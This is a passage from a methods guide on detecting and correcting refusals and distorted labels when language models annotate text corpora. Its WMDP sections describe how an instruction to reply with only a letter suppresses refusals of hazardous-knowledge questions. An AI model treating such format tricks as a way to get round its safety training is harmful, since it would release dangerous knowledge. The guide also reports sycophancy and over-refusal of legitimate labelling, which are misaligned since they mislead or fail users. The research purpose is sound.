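| First token | Plain prompt | Plain prompt with a mask | Label-only instruction |
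|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (opening a refusal) | 0.70 | removed | 0.05 |
| "benign" | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| "hateful" | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| All others | 0.13 | removed | 0.05 |
| Answer mass before any mask | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

The rescaled score for benign is about 0.7 with either the mask or the instruction. The user can still tell from the low answer mass that something is wrong when the mask is used, but the answer mass looks normal with the instruction, so the user would have to run the prompt without it to discover the refusal.

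Masking is guaranteed not to make the correct answer less likely, unless the correct response is to decline and the format has no option for declining.

### The same questions with and without options

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that an instruction can stop a refusal from forming. The researchers used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question twice, once with its four options and once as an open question. For the open version, they reworded 830 questions that depended on the options, for example by changing "Which of the following" to "What".

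The researchers sampled ten replies to each open question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and searched them for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". About 10% of Llama's replies and 1.3% of Qwen's were refusals. For the multiple-choice version, they took the most likely next token and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal.

By this measure, the models almost never refused the multiple-choice questions, including those that Llama had refused at least six times out of ten as open questions. Llama answered those questions about as accurately as ones it had never refused, so it could pick out answers that it usually declined to give in its own words.

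The multiple-choice prompt differed from the open one in two ways, since it listed the options and also told the model to reply with only a letter. To find out which mattered, the researchers took 154 questions that Llama had mostly refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. They kept the options and varied the instructions:

| Instructions accompanying the options | Probability of the refusal token |
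|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 |
| A sentence saying that one option is correct | 0.34–0.52 |
| The same sentence and an instruction to reply with only a letter | about 0.05 |

(The refusal token is "I", which opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals of the open questions and 1.7% of its other replies.)

The instruction to answer only with a letter therefore accounted for most of the change, and listing the options alone did not remove the refusal. Three wordings of the instruction had similar effects, and where it appeared in the prompt made no clear difference. Qwen behaved similarly on a smaller set of 40 questions. The result also fits an earlier case, in which Llama-2-7b refused MMLU's moral scenarios even though they listed answer options.

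Choosing questions that Llama had answered correctly under the letter-only instruction partly guarantees a low refusal probability there. This selection probably matters little, because Llama gave a letter for nearly all the questions it had mostly refused, and the questions it got wrong showed the same pattern.

A more serious problem is that a single letter reveals much less than a written explanation. The model may refuse less often because it is asked for less information, which could be reasonable. The experiment can't distinguish this from a failure of the model's safety training, because the instruction changes both the format and the amount of information requested.

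### Reading the model layer by layer

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which revises the result of the one before. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36. Normally only the last layer produces token probabilities. Epifantsev and colleagues used the tuned lens, which trains a small translator for each layer to estimate the model's final output from that layer's state. The estimates show roughly at which layer the model's first token is settled.

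For open questions, the probability of the refusal token in Llama rose gradually from about layer 11, and rose further for questions the model mostly refused. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero in every layer. Qwen showed the same two patterns, with the jump between layers 22 and 25. As far as these readings can show, the refusal never built up for multiple-choice questions, rather than building up and then being overtaken by a letter at the end.

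The researchers also measured how closely the model's internal activity matched a pattern typical of prompts that it refuses. A similarity of 0 means no match and 1 means a perfect match. These are the values for Llama at layer 11, where the pattern was clearest:

| Input | Similarity to the refusal pattern |
|---|---|
| Harmful comparison prompts | about 0.34 |
| Open questions that Llama mostly refused | 0.11–0.12 |
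| The same questions as multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless comparison prompts | about 0.03 |

By this measure, the multiple-choice versions were almost indistinguishable from harmless prompts. The evidence from Qwen is much weaker, because all its values were close to zero and it had refused only 67 of the questions in open form.

Neither reading proves that choosing a letter suppresses the refusal, since both could result from something else in the prompt. Epifantsev and colleagues tested this by disabling attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. When they disabled the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and that of the refusal token rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little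 effect.

This is causal evidence that the two processes compete, but the effect is small. The refusal token reached only 0.05, compared with about 0.5 when there was no letter-only instruction, so these ten heads explain only a small part of the suppression. In Qwen, the refusal did not return. One sentence in the paper's limitations may also mean that the refusal did not return in Llama when the letter-only instruction was in the system prompt, the part of the input that sets general rules. If so, the causal test leaves out an important case.

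The study covers two small models and one benchmark, and it is about answering dangerous questions rather than labelling texts. Models also sometimes refuse even when asked for a label, as when Doubao refused to classify political requests about China and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to judge other models' replies. Filters could explain such cases, because a filter separate from the model might not be affected by an instruction about the format.

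### What a forced-choice score measures

A WMDP score measures what a model knows, so two models with the same knowledge could get the same score even if one refused every open question and the other answered them all. Testing whether a model refuses requires asking it the open questions as well.

When nearly every text in a corpus has a label, as in Hilbig's tests, the labels don't show how often the models would have declined if the prompt and settings had allowed it.

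Larger models also get different safety scores in different formats. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same 220 questions with and without answer options. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. In the table, a higher score means more safe or correct answers, and the differences come from unrounded figures:

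| Test | With options | Without options | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Resisting the user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format can change which model looks safer. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus 4.6 when given options (57.1% to 42.1%), but less often without them (60.0% to 75.0%). Gringras suggests that the options show the model the sycophantic answer, whereas in an open reply it has to produce its own. That would be relevant to labelling too, because a list of labels also shows the model possible answers.

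These gaps of 5 to 20 points don't measure the effect of format alone, because software extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice replies while another language model judged the open ones. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole method of measurement rather than to a change in the models' underlying safety. None of the four tests measures refusals of dangerous requests, so the results support the general point about format but can't confirm the mechanism that Epifantsev and colleagues propose.

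### When every option is wrong

A model can have a reason to decline that is unrelated to safety, such as none of the options being right. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Wait, that's not an option* by giving models questions with two wrong answers and telling them to reply only with A or B. The prompt either warned that the right answer might be missing, gave no hint, or told the model to choose an option regardless. A model scored a point if it objected that neither option was right or gave the correct answer anyway.

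These are some of the results for simple arithmetic. The last column shows accuracy when one of the two options was right.

| Model | With warning | No hint | Told to choose | Accuracy with a right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
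| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, tuned | 53.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 89.1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could evidently detect that neither option was right, but it almost never rejected both unless the prompt included a sentence raising that possibility. GPT-4o chose a wrong answer nearly every time, even with that sentence in the prompt.

Base models often did better than their tuned versions, which suggests that training a model to follow instructions can make it less likely to object. The pattern has exceptions. Without a hint, DeepSeekMath-7B scored 92% as a base model and 12% after instruction tuning, but 100% after further training on human preferences. The wording of the instruction also mattered a lot. Llama 3.1-405B's score rose from 42.5% to an average of 80.2% across six versions.

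People make the same mistake, though less often than many of the models. Góral and colleagues gave 50 participants 30 questions, three of which had no right option. On average they caught two of the three, and 14 people caught none. (The paper also says that over 80% of participants struggled with these questions. That can't be right if it means missing at least one, because the average implies that at least 29 of the 50 caught all three.)

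The researchers also wrote 50 questions for which every option was clearly wrong or unsafe, such as bad advice on using household chemicals. GPT-4o declined to choose in 98% of cases with the warning, 88% without a hint and 68% when told to choose. For Llama 3.1-405B, the figures were 100%, 96% and 82%. A firmer instruction to choose therefore reduced refusals in much larger models than the two that Epifantsev and colleagues examined. This experiment recorded only the replies, so it can't show whether the refusals never formed or formed but were outweighed at the end.

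These models are now old, but newer systems have the same problem. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models built for making decisions, using lists with every correct choice removed. The models' average confidence in their picks was still 0.49 to 0.71 on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 0.74 to 0.87 on two other datasets, one of them made up of European Court of Human Rights cases.

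Adding "none of the above" helped a lot in some cases. The models chose it for 93% to 100% of the lists of random wrong choices, 79% to 88% of the HotpotQA lists with more plausible wrong choices, and only 7% to 37% of the lists from the court cases. An abstain label lets a model decline, but the user can't assume the model will use it whenever it should.

### Is the forced label worth having?

For many labelling tasks, the user has good reason to want the forced label. Someone who classifies hateful posts to study or remove them is not asking the model to write any. A refusal here is a mistake that can distort the corpus totals. If a clear instruction prevents the refusal, the user gets a label that the model could already give.

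The WMDP results offer some support for this view. When Llama was forced to choose an answer, it was about as accurate on questions it mostly refused in open form as on the others. But these questions have factual answers, so the result may not carry over to judgements about sarcasm, stance or hate.

In other cases, the model is right to decline, and a forced label would be made up. A post may be too short to show which side its author supports, or the list may contain no suitable label. Sometimes the label itself could do harm, for instance if a prompt asks the model to judge from a named private person's posts whether they are gay. The model's answer might be a guess but would look like a finding in the finished dataset.

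Whether a forced label is useful depends on why the model would have declined. If a slur in the text triggered the refusal, the label may still be good, but if the text lacks the necessary information, no instruction can supply it. Neither the label nor a high probability shows which of these happened, since models can also pick confidently from lists with no right answer.

For legitimate tasks, it seems reasonable to ask for a label but let the model abstain. Instructing the model to always choose a label makes sense only when the user knows that every text fits one of the labels and can check the results against human judgements.

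### How providers signal refusals and blocks

Besides applying the mask, commercial providers' interfaces can report a refusal or a block separately from the label. When this happens, the output may not match the schema.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, so the output may not match it. The response has the stop reason "refusal" but still has status code 200, which normally means success. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that recent Claude models have safety classifiers, separate from the user's labeling task, that can decline a request. Such a refusal may arrive with no content or after part of the reply, and the user should discard any partial text. The response can also name a policy area, such as cybersecurity. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger these classifiers too.

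According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a refusal may not follow the schema, so the response carries it in a separate field or item called "refusal". If a content filter interrupts the reply, the finish reason is "content_filter" and the JSON may be incomplete. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI promised a match with the schema only for replies that contain no refusal and finish normally.

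Google's two interfaces report blocks differently. For the Gemini API, Google's *Safety settings* describes an error with status code 400 and a reason such as "safety" or "prohibited_content". On Google Cloud, according to *Safety and content filters*, the response gives a block reason for the prompt or a finish reason for the reply, and the filter clears the content field. In both cases, no label is returned, so the schema has no output to constrain.

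| Interface | Signal | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Stop reason "refusal", with status 200 | Missing, partial or outside the schema |
| OpenAI, refusal | Separate "refusal" field or item | The refusal need not follow the schema |
| OpenAI, filter | Finish reason "content_filter" | JSON may be incomplete |
| Gemini API, block | Error 400 with a reason code | No content |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, block | Block reason or finish reason | No content |

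Software should check these signals before it reads the label. A program that counts only errors will miss Claude's refusals, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refused item in a large batch also comes back as "succeeded". The worst mistake is to fill empty fields with a default such as "benign", because every blocked item then gets that label.

The reason code is not a reliable label either. Google says the "prohibited content" code usually means child sexual abuse material, but its filter returned that code for some of the crisis texts in *CRADLE Bench*. Google's adjustable filters, including the one for hate speech, are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but users can't turn off the built-in protections.

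If the user turns on Anthropic's automatic fallback, another Claude model answers when the first one declines. This leaves fewer gaps in the corpus, but the most sensitive texts may have labels from a different model. Storing the model name returned with each response makes it possible to identify those labels. Fields that ask for step-by-step reasoning, such as one placed before the label, can also trigger a refusal. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

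These signals only cover explicit refusals by the model or filter. OpenAI warns that its models always try to follow the schema and may invent content when the input doesn't fit the task. It suggests telling the model what to return in such cases, which requires adding a label for them if the list is fixed. Google's *Structured outputs* recommends the feature for classification, but its moderation example allows only two decisions, spam and not spam. A model that would otherwise refuse would have to pick one of them or put its objection in a text field.

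Users who run an open model with an ordinary mask on their own computers have no separate refusal field unless they build one.

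## How can a user tell that labels are distorted?

Stop codes and refusal fields reveal only the refusals that a provider reports. They do not reveal forced labels, misread first tokens or a bias toward one label, so the user has to check for these separately. The easiest checks use numbers the software already computes, and the most laborious need people to label texts. It makes sense to start with the easiest, because their results show what to examine in the later ones.

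### Log the answer mass and the top token

With an open model, this check takes almost no extra computation, because first-token scoring already computes the probability of every token. Before any masking, calibration or rescaling, the software should store the probability of each label, the sum of these probabilities (the answer mass), and the most likely token in the whole vocabulary for each text. If the stored answer mass is exactly 1 for every text, the software is probably recording the probabilities after masking.

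A text needs a closer look if the probability on non-label tokens is larger than the gap between the two leading labels (the condition from Wiegreffe and colleagues). This rule catches every case where the top token is not a label, but the top token is still worth storing as a clue to the cause. "Sure" suggests that a label comes later in the reply, while "I" or "Sorry" suggests a refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues treated every non-label top token as a refusal, which would also count harmless openings.

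Flagged labels can still be right, as Llama-3.1-8B's often were on MMLU. A flag is a reason to read the reply, and if flags are much more common for one topic or predicted label, the user should read its flagged replies first.

This check does not detect a label prior or refusals that a label-only instruction or a prefilled opening has suppressed. To find the suppressed refusals, the user can run a few hundred texts with and without the instruction or opening and compare the answer mass.

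### When the interface returns few probabilities or none

Commercial interfaces return at most a short list of likely tokens. This is often enough to put limits on the answer mass. Let m be the total probability of the label tokens on the list, T the total for all listed tokens, and s the probability of the least likely one. If j label tokens are missing from the list, each has a probability of at most s, and together they have at most 1 − T. The answer mass M therefore satisfies

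m ≤ M ≤ m + min(j × s, 1 − T).

Suppose "benign" has a probability of 0.12, "hateful" is missing from the 20 listed tokens, and the least likely listed token has 0.001. "Hateful" can't have more than 0.001, or it would be on the list. The answer mass is therefore between 0.12 and 0.121, which is low enough to flag the text even though the exact probability of "hateful" is unknown. The top token alone can also limit the answer mass. If it is "I" with a probability of 0.70, the answer mass is at most 0.30.

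OpenAI's developer reference lists token probabilities as output that the user must request. Whether a request works depends on the model and the settings. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posted a working request for the top 20 tokens from GPT-4.1-nano. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another user reported that the same kind of request worked with GPT-5.4 but not with GPT-5.4-mini, which gave no useful error message.

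Enforcing a JSON schema guarantees a valid label but can also remove the probabilities needed to check it. According to a user's post titled *GPT-5.1/5.2*, both models returned probabilities for ordinary text but an empty list once the user enforced a schema. The user wanted the probabilities as a confidence signal for classification labels. These are individual reports, and providers change their interfaces without much notice. Before starting a large job, a user can send a test request to the exact model, with the exact schema, to see whether it returns probabilities.

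If no probabilities are available, the user can let the model answer freely on a random sample and count the refusals. If none of n replies is a refusal, the refusal rate for the whole corpus is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 1% for 300 replies. A small group of sensitive posts could still have a much higher rate, so it needs its own sample.

### Use the opening token as a warning

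The first token can sometimes identify a refusal before the model writes the rest. Epifantsev and colleagues compared the openings of refusals and other replies to their open questions. The last row of this table follows from their counts:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening token | "I" | "I" or "As" |
| Refusals that began with it | 99.5% of 3,713 | 94.4% of 375 |
| Other replies that began with it | 1.7% of 32,967 | 0.8% of 28,969 |
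| Share of replies with this opening that were refusals | 87% | 60% |

The signal looks almost as good for Qwen as for Llama, but two in five of the Qwen replies it flags are false alarms. Qwen refused so rarely that wrongly flagging just 0.8% of its other replies was enough to produce that share. The 99.5% figure is also partly a result of how the researchers found refusals, which was by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Refusals worded differently were more likely to be counted as other replies.

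The signal also depends on the prompt. These were factual questions, and about 59% of Llama's other replies began with "The" or "To". If the prompt asks for a judgement with reasons, many good answers will start with "I think", and if the labels are lettered A to I, "I" is itself a label.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, had the same difficulty when they asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles. They needed separate lists of refusal phrases for GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek in English and DeepSeek in Chinese. DeepSeek often returned an error code, which has no opening token. In the first run, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals cited the article's length, so a typical refusal opening does not show that the content caused the refusal.

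A user can build a list for their own task by collecting a few hundred free-text replies, sorting them by first token and reading some from each group. The user needs to check the list again whenever the model, language or prompt changes.

### Compare the token with the written reply

A user can compare the label from the first-token scores with the label in the model's full reply to the same prompt, and count how often they differ. This requires generating a full reply for each text checked, but a sample is usually enough. With 400 random texts, a mismatch rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

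The comparison depends on an extractor, a program or model that finds the chosen label in the reply. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies to opinion questions by hand and tested several extractors on a held-out part:

| Extractor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| String matching | 55% |
| Mistral-7B, prompted without examples | 35% |
| Mistral-7B, prompted with four examples | 72% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
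| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

A poor extractor can cause most of the measured mismatches between the first token and the written reply. If the two really differ on 10% of texts, an extractor that misreads 28% of replies could raise the measured rate to as much as 38%. Eighty labelled replies were enough to avoid most of this problem, and a person can label that many in an afternoon. Current models would probably extract labels better than a prompted 7B model from 2023, but the user should still check about 100 replies by hand.

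Comparing the label read from the first token with the label in the full response catches refusals, long introductions before the answer, and cases where "A" is an article rather than an answer choice. It doesn't catch errors that affect both labels equally, such as a bias toward the word "benign".

### How well do refusal detectors work?

Some of the written replies will contain no label, and the user needs to know which are refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing chatbots, describes detecting refusals by searching for phrases, using a trained classifier, or asking a general language model to judge. It warns that ready-made classifiers may miss the refusal wording of a particular application.

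Searching replies for refusal phrases takes little effort but is error-prone. *SLDR* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, counts any reply containing "sorry", "cannot" or "it is not" as a refusal. On a labelling task, that would include the valid answer "it is not hateful". *Refusal Is Not Scored* combines a phrase list with a rule that any reply under 50 characters is a refusal. It exempts numerical ratings from the length rule, which would also wrongly count one-word labels as refusals.

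Even punctuation can change the measured refusal rate. In the same study, the original phrase list missed 20 of Llama's refusals, all to prompts about North Koreans, because they contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe. Counting them raised the refusal rate for North Korean prompts from 1.15 to 1.76 times the rate for American ones.

Two studies compared phrase lists with models trained to recognise refusals or unsafe text, using human labels as the standard. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) used replies to harmful instructions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them.

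| Study | Replies | Phrase list, accuracy | Phrase list, refusals found | Trained model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | 50 | 68% | 36% | 86% |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 401 | 90.0% | not given | 96.3% |

The phrase list in *Beyond a Single Direction* labeled no answers as refusals, but it missed almost two thirds of the refusals. The XSTest figures include only replies on which all three human annotators agreed. On the full set of 450, the trained model matched the majority of annotators 89.5% of the time.

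*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends using phrase matching on XSTest by citing an earlier comparison in which phrase matching came close to human judgement. The paper also found that Llama Guard 3 usually reported fewer unnecessary refusals than phrase matching did. Since phrase matching was the baseline, this doesn't show which method was right. But Llama Guard 3 was built to judge whether a reply is safe, so it may not be the best tool for judging whether a reply answers the question.

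Glass and Miron (2026) report the widest range of results. In *COMPORCA*, they searched 4.2 million training examples for replies that fail to deliver what the user asked for. On 450 examples with human labels, two phrase lists found 4.1% and 5.4% of such replies, and three trained classifiers found between 0.4% and 17.0%. WildGuard, a moderation model that can judge whether a reply refuses a request, found 94.1%.

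Much of this gap arises because Glass and Miron also count replies explaining that a passage doesn't contain the answer, which most phrase lists weren't designed to find. Their broad definition is useful for labelling because any reply without a label leaves a missing value in the data. Their rule for multiple-choice questions also suits an abstain label. Choosing "not enough information" counts as an answer if it is a listed option, and as a failure to answer if it isn't.

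When refusals are rare, a detector that catches nearly all of them can still produce mostly false alarms. Only 19.5% of WildGuard's flags matched Glass and Miron's own labels across the corpus, where about 1.3% of examples were clear failures to answer. Some of the other flags may have been right, because the human check found failures in 4 of 150 examples labeled compliant. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve tweets on contested topics, and gpt-5.6-luna refused 0.45% of the time. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of that model's normal replies would report more than twice as many false refusals as real ones.

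General models used as judges can be unstable. Glass and Miron ran LongCat-2.0 as a judge five times. Each run flagged about 3% of the corpus, but more than half of those flags did not appear in all five runs. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found only 8.7% of the failures in the human-labelled set, mainly because it accepted replies saying that the input did not support an answer.

Partial refusals are difficult for every method. Khorramrouz and Levy combined phrases with a prompted model and agreed with two annotators about 92% of the time, but only about half the time on partial refusals. Because 86% of the replies were full refusals, always answering "refusal" would have scored almost as well overall. *Refusal Is Not Scored* recommends a separate category for replies that begin with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer. In labelling, such a reply may contain a good label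 that first-token scoring would miss.

One advantage of labelling is that the user knows what a valid answer looks like. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked for valid answers in their own task by asking the judge whether the reply could itself be a social media post, and found that this worked better than keywords. The equivalent question for labelling is whether the reply assigns a permitted label to the text. Only replies that fail this test need sorting into refusals, requests for clarification and format errors, and in most corpora few enough will fail that a person can check a good share of them.

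### Change the options and remove the text

The next check is for a label prior, and it requires several runs on the same few hundred texts. Changing one thing at a time between runs helps separate the causes.

1. Reverse the order of the labels. Suppose 30 of 300 posts get a different label, and in 27 of these cases the model picked the first option both times. That indicates a preference for the first position or its letter. If the changes are evenly split, they are more likely to be close decisions.
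2. Keep the order but swap the letters, if the labels have any. This shows whether the model favours the letter or the position.
3. Rename a label without changing its definition, for example from "benign" to "acceptable". If the share of posts with that label changes a lot, the word itself is affecting the result.
4. If the prompt contains a sample answer, change it. A shift towards the new sample means that the model is copying.
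5. Replace the text with several empty inputs, such as "N/A" and a blank line, and record the label probabilities and the answer mass.

A high "benign" score for an empty post does not prove bias. A chat model may respond to an empty post by asking for the missing text, which *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts as neither a refusal nor an answer. The label probabilities then describe a different situation from ordinary labelling. A low answer mass on the empty post is a sign that this has happened.

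These tests miss any error that depends on the meaning of the text. A model that labels every sarcastic attack as benign will do so in any label order and under most label names. A model that always refuses also looks stable, so the user should count refusals separately.

### Compare with human labels by class and topic

Comparing the model's labels with human labels is the most expensive check and the only one that shows whether the model's labels are right. The annotators should label the texts without seeing the model's answers, and the sample should include texts for which the model gave no label.

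Overall accuracy can hide serious faults. Llama-2-7b refused every question in one MMLU subject, but failing one of the 57 subjects completely lowers the total by less than 2 points if all subjects count equally. Overall accuracy can also hide errors on a rare class. If 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful and a model misses half of them but makes no other errors, its accuracy is still 97.5%.

Glass and Miron's validation shows how much the choice of measure matters. They sampled the same number of examples from groups of very different sizes, then weighted the results to match the corpus. For the labels on which all five runs agreed, weighting raised agreement with the human labels from 92.0% to 97.2% but lowered Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, from 0.84 to 0.44. Most of the corpus is easy to label, so high overall agreement shows little about the rare cases.

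The user should therefore calculate both the false benign rate and the false alarm rate for each important topic or group. This requires enough examples of the rare class. If 5% of posts are hateful, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 hateful posts, and a false benign rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Adding posts that the model labelled hateful helps measure the false alarm rate but not the false benign rate, because the hateful posts it missed are among those it labelled benign. To find more of these, the user can sample more heavily from posts labelled benign that have a low answer mass, a nearly even score or a sensitive topic, and then weight each sampling group by its share of the corpus.

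Test results can also go out of date. Dai and colleagues repeated their test every two weeks and found that GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related articles rose substantially in August 2025, without an announcement from OpenAI. Rerunning a fixed set of human-labeled texts with each new batch of data helps to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the corpus.

### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that confirms it |
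|---|---|---|
| Low answer mass, with "I" or an apology as the top token | Refusal | Let the model reply freely and read the text |
| Low answer mass, with "Sure", "The" or a space as the top token | The label comes later in the reply | Read the label from the text or from a later position |
| High answer mass, but token and text disagree | A label token used as an ordinary word, such as "A" | Read the words that follow the token |
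| Normal answer mass, but the model declines when it can reply freely | The instruction or prefilled opening hides refusals | Run the same texts without it |
| Answer mass of exactly 1 on every text | Probabilities recorded after the mask | Request the same labels without the schema |
| Labels change with the order of the options | Preference for a position or letter | Change the order and the letters separately |
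| One label is too common on every topic, in any order | Preference for the label word, or an unclear definition | Rename the label, then compare with human labels |
| Missing labels cluster in one topic or class | Refusals or blocked responses | Compare stop codes and free replies by topic |
| A reasoning model leaves many labels blank | The reply reached its token limit | Check the finish reason and raise the limit |
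| Labels are too mild or too harsh only on sensitive topics | Caution, or texts that are harder to interpret | Compare errors by class with those on an ordinary topic of similar difficulty |
| Prevalence jumps between two batches | A change in the model or filter, or a real change in the corpus | Run the fixed set of texts again |

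## How should refused items be recorded and totals corrected?

Once a user has found the refusals, they have to decide what to enter for them. In the 1,000-post corpus, the model correctly labelled 180 posts hateful and refused 155. The true prevalence is 30%, but the reported figure depends heavily on the treatment of the refused posts:

| Treatment of the 155 refused posts | Reported share of hateful posts |
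|---|---|
| Count them as benign | 18.0% |
| Drop them | 21.3% |
| Count them as hateful | 33.5% |
| Retry them, or send them to another model | Anywhere from 18.0% to 33.5% |
| Have people label them all correctly | 30.0% |
| Keep refusal as its own outcome | 18.0% hateful, 66.5% benign, 15.5% refused |

### Retries, second models and separate outcomes

Retrying makes sense when the failure has nothing to do with the post, as with a timeout or an empty reply. Bruinsma and colleagues retried failed requests in their study of Swedish political issues, but 1,952 replies came back blank without an error code, so the software stored them as complete. The researchers noticed this only in a later audit. They kept these replies as missing and recommend retrying blank replies in future. DeepSeek produced 1,720 of them, and all but one had hit the token limit, so a retry would probably also need a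 higher limit.

Retrying a refusal until a label appears is riskier, because it keeps only the model's less typical replies. Suppose the model refuses a hateful post 90% of the time, calls it benign 7% of the time and calls it hateful 3% of the time. With enough retries the post always gets a label, and that label is "benign" 70% of the time, the same as the rescaled score. If all 120 refused hateful posts behaved like this and the 35 benign ones came back as benign, the total would be (180 + 36) / 1,000 = 21.6%. That is almost as wrong as dropping the refusals, and the user would have no missing rows to reveal the problem. These numbers are invented, but a bias in this direction is plausible, since the model may be more likely to refuse when it has recognised the post as hateful.

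Abstentions can disappear in the same way. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 labeled short claims as fake news, not fake news or indeterminate, in batches of up to 50. It marked one whole batch indeterminate, but when the researchers ran the same prompt again, all 50 labels changed to "not fake news". A user who retried until each claim had a definite label would have recorded 50 definite labels and no abstentions. It is safer to fix the number of attempts in advance, store every reply and report how many items the model refused on the first try.

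Sending the refusals to another model means that two models with different standards label different parts of the corpus. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. In the 1,000-post corpus, the choice between two fallback models would move the total by one percentage point for every ten refused posts on which they disagree. The user can estimate how far the standards differ by having the fallback model label a few hundred posts that the first model answered, though the difference could be larger on the refused posts.

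Recording refusals as a separate outcome adds no error, but the prevalence still depends on how they are counted. Bruinsma and colleagues included refusals in the denominator when they described how models behave, and left them out when they averaged the positions in the models' texts. Grok wrote 74 texts about introducing a third legal gender and refused three times. The texts averaged −0.459 on a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), and counting the refusals as neutral would change this to −0.442. Refusal rates in the study ranged from 0.1% for Mistral to 2.9% for DeepSeek, so the choice of how to count refusals would matter more for some models than for others.

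### Bounds on the true total

If the answered posts have correct labels, the user can limit the prevalence without knowing anything about the refused ones. Let N be the number of posts, H the number labelled hateful and R the number refused. Then

H / N ≤ prevalence ≤ (H + R) / N.

The lower limit is the share of hateful posts if every refused post is benign, and the upper limit is the share if every refused post is hateful. For the 1,000 posts, the limits are 18.0% and 33.5%, and the difference of 15.5 percentage points equals the refusal rate.

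The bounds are especially useful for comparing groups. In the earlier example, 30% of the posts about each of two groups were hateful, but the model refused far more of the hateful posts about group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence after dropping refusals | 11.9% | 26.5% |
| Lower bound | 9.0% | 24.0% |
| Upper bound | 33.5% | 33.5% |

The bounds overlap, so the labels can't establish that either group receives more hate.

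Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, propose bounds of the same form for texts whose correct label is unclear. They warn that coding all unclear texts as zero can improve agreement between annotators while making the measure less valid. They recommend treating a text as unclear whenever another label is defensible, because marking too many texts as unclear only widens the bounds, while missing some can make them too narrow. By the same reasoning, blocked and unusable replies belong in R along with the refusals.

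### What 50 human labels add

Bounds 15.5 points apart may be too wide to answer the research question. A small human sample can narrow them considerably. Suppose people label 50 of the 155 refused posts, chosen at random, and find that 39 (78%) are hateful. The estimate for the corpus is then

(180 + 155 × 39/50) / 1,000 = 30.1%.

The only uncertainty comes from the 105 refused posts that nobody read. The 95% margin of error is

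1.96 × (155 / 1,000) × √[(0.78 × 0.22 / 49) × (1 − 50/155)] = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points, which gives a range of 28.6% to 31.6%. The last factor is there because people read almost a third of the refused posts. If the 1,000 posts are themselves a random sample from a larger collection, the margin for that collection is about 3.2 points.

Labeling 50 random posts from the whole corpus by hand would give a margin of error of about 12 points. Labeling 50 of the refused posts gives a much smaller margin because those are the posts with missing labels, but this relies on the other 845 labels being right. The 50 refused posts also have to be chosen at random. If the annotators skip the most disturbing ones, the estimate will probably be too low.

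### Prediction-powered inference

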